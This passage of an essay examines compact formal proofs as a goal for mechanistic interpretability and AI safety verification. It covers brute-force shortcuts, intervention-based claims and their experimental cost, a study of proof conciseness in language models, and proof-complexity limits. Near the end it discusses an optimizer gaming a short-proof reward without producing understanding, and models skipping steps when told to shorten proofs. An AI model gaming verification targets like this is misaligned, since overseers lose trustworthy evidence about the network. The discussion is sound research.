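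By these standards, a record of running the network on one input is a valid explanation. It is causal, accurate and open to refutation, but it isn't simple, predicts nothing new and treats each input separately. It also counts as easy to vary, because small changes to single weights usually make no difference to performance. Brute force therefore meets the requirement for a causal chain, and has to be excluded by requiring explanations to be simple and hard to vary.

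They call compact proofs promising because the method takes many of these qualities into account and directly rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Jaburi also co-wrote the group-multiplication proofs. They add that non-vacuous bounds generally require causal-mechanistic explanations. That fits the proofs people have written from interpretations, but it is too strong as a general claim, because interval propagation gives useful bounds for networks trained to fit it, with no explanation beyond the arithmetic of the layers.

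### Putting the mechanism into the statement

The other way to deal with twins is to prove something that is true of only one of them. A statement about interventions can do this, such as "If you replace the outputs of these two heads with their outputs on another prompt, the model gives the other prompt's answer at least 90% of the time."

The rule allows most shortcuts, since someone could also prove this statement by brute force. But that matters much less, because readers now learn about the mechanism from the theorem and don't need the proof for that.

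He and colleagues worked out what such claims cost to establish by experiment. For each claim, they consider the mechanism closest to the real one that would make the claim false. The information distance, D, is the average evidence per trial that distinguishes the two when the experimenter chooses the best trials. If D is zero, no experiment of that kind can settle the claim. Otherwise, a test that is sure to confirm the claim eventually, and has at most a probability α of confirming a false one, needs on average at least

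ln(1/α) / D

trials. For a risk of 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3. Suppose the claim is that some set of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, and only one set does, with a true rate of 92%. Then D is about 0.0024, and the test needs at least 1,260 trials or so. If the true rate is 91%, it needs about 5,200. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the cost.

The team then tested claims of this kind on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They registered each claim in advance, along with a predicted range for the number of interventions needed to test it. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each, and the number fell within the predicted range 89% of the time. When researchers used a less careful method and simply estimated success rates from 100 prompts, 38% of the time they accepted claims that were false by half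 a percentage point.

It takes far more work to show that nothing smaller would be enough. Ruling out every individual head took about a thousand interventions, and ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. These results are also statistical, so the full-cost rule excludes them, and like other results based on samples, they can miss rare exceptions.

Knowing which heads carry an answer is not enough to show how they compute it. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, which an intervention can establish, from causal role, which is what a component does. The same intervention effect may fit several accounts of that role. For instance, when researchers switch off an attention head, later components can partly compensate, so the change in output reflects both the head and the rest of the network. To distinguish the accounts, researchers need more specific predictions about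 which internal values should change and which shouldn't.

The main drawback of this rule is that someone has to know or guess the mechanism in order to write the statement. Gross wanted a target for an automated system that would discover mechanisms nobody had thought of, and putting the mechanism in the theorem gives up part of that aim. The rule also excludes proofs that explain one behaviour well but don't extend to interventions. For example, the 23 checks on the circuit can't be used to predict what happens if half of it fails.

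### Widening the distribution

Extending a proof to more inputs doesn't require knowing the mechanism in advance. Gross suggested to Filan that a safety proof could cover every sequence up to some length, with a second model judging whether each output is dangerous. This would make brute force infeasible and stored answers useless.

He thinks even a narrow claim can be powerful if it covers every case. For example, a proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print" also rules out attackers running whatever code they like, since that code could print something.

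Widening the input distribution does not help distinguish two networks that give the same output on every input. A claim about the wider distribution may also be false when the narrower claim is true. And if a network has only memorized random labels, new inputs have no correct labels, so there is no accuracy on them to prove, though a proof that shows where each label is stored could explain the network very well.

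### Do concise proofs avoid brute force?

The gaps in these rules would matter less if shorter proofs usually contained more insight. AI-written mathematics offers some indirect evidence on whether they do. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) compared language models on 382 competition problems and scored several qualities of their correct proofs separately.

The conciseness score came from having a model shorten each proof as far as possible without changing the argument, then comparing the word counts. For computational ease, a model compared two correct proofs of the same result and chose the one that relied less on enumeration, case checking and heavy calculation.

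The two scores are moderately correlated across the 13 main models. The rank correlation calculated from the published ratings is 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It falls to 0.31 without DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, which take the top two places on both scores. Grok 4.1 Fast ranks fourth for conciseness and tenth for avoiding brute force, and Qwen3.5-397B is the reverse.

The correlation is weak support for treating length as a sign of insight, because it compares models, not individual proofs. The conciseness score measures padding, so a proof that works through a hundred cases without a wasted word would count as concise. A proof can also avoid brute force without giving insight.

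Petrov and colleagues tested the effect of pressure more directly in a second experiment, by telling the models to write shorter proofs. With the stronger of two prompts, the share of problems with a correct and complete solution fell by a median of 10.9 percentage points, and by 31.7 points for the worst-affected model. Models skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. A sound verifier would reject such proofs, so an optimizer whose proofs were checked by one would have to shorten them in valid ways, such as the shortcuts in the table.

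### Rewarding a machine for short proofs

Gross argues that proofs should be both short and tight, because a tight bound stops an explanation from leaving out anything important and a limit on length stops it from listing everything. Soundness stops it from assuming the answer. He also expects the choice of theorem to matter less as proofs get shorter, because he thinks compression and generalisation go together. A very short proof of even a crude safety property would probably reveal the parts of the network that matter for safety more broadly. He described the link between compression and generalisation as a general trend or hypothesis, not an established result.

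Filan raised the worry that someone could train a model to produce compact proofs, read one, and understand no more than before. Gross agreed that a reader can't necessarily be "enlightened just by reading the proof as it stands", but said that such a proof would show that a compact explanation exists. It would then have to be translated from "the language of math" into "the language of your brain". He was optimistic about this if the proof is short enough, and suggested separating the part about the idealized model from the part that matches it to the real network.

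The opposing argument is that an optimizer need not produce understanding if something else earns the same reward. It can try a hundred bounding strategies and find one that works without finding out why. If it can also change the network, it can fit the network to the proof, as certified training did. Gross's reply about translation works for Zagier's proof, whose formula contains the reason it is true, but not for a single check under a built-in symmetry, which contains nothing about the rest of the mechanism to translate.

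Fixing the network, the proof system and the distribution would remove most of the known shortcuts. Which ones remain depends on the network. For a large network trained in the ordinary way, brute force is infeasible, interval bounds are usually vacuous and there may be no exact symmetry, so it would be hard to meet the target with a shortcut. But proofs based on interpretations are also vacuous for such networks, so Gross's claim remains untested on the networks that matter most.

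A small-scale test would be fairly simple. A search program could look for short, tight proofs about the 151 max-of-four networks, and people could use the best proofs to predict how the networks respond to interventions. If their predictions were no better than those of people who had seen only the networks' outputs, the target would have failed.

### Why nobody can rule out a short, opaque proof

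A theorem that every short, tight proof is illuminating would settle the matter, but it can't be true of all networks, because a network with a built-in symmetry can have a short, tight proof that isn't illuminating. The theorem would have to apply to a narrower class, such as networks produced by ordinary training, and it is unclear how to define that class precisely enough to prove anything about it.

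The theorem would also need a definition of "illuminating". A proof might count as illuminating if a person who has it can predict the effects of interventions with little further calculation. Even then, someone could disguise a clear proof. If the proof uses the product of two matrices, AB, they could replace A with AR and B with R⁻¹B, where R is a randomly chosen invertible matrix. This scrambles any pattern in the separate matrices but leaves their product unchanged. So a short, clear proof may have many obscure versions that are nearly as short, and the theorem might hold only for the very shortest proofs.

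Finding the shortest proof, or showing that none is shorter than a given length, is extremely hard. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, so nobody can check every candidate even at that length. A general argument that no shorter proof exists would have to exclude all the candidates at once, including those that use methods nobody has thought of. Logicians have ruled out short proofs of the pigeonhole principle in resolution, but their result doesn't show that stronger systems allow short proofs by counting.

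If someone showed that, in every proof system a computer can check efficiently, some true statements of propositional logic need proofs longer than any polynomial in the statement's length, that would imply P ≠ NP, which is one of the hardest open problems in computer science to prove. Even then, the result wouldn't establish anything definite about a particular network, because it would concern statements that grow without limit, and a trained network has a fixed size.
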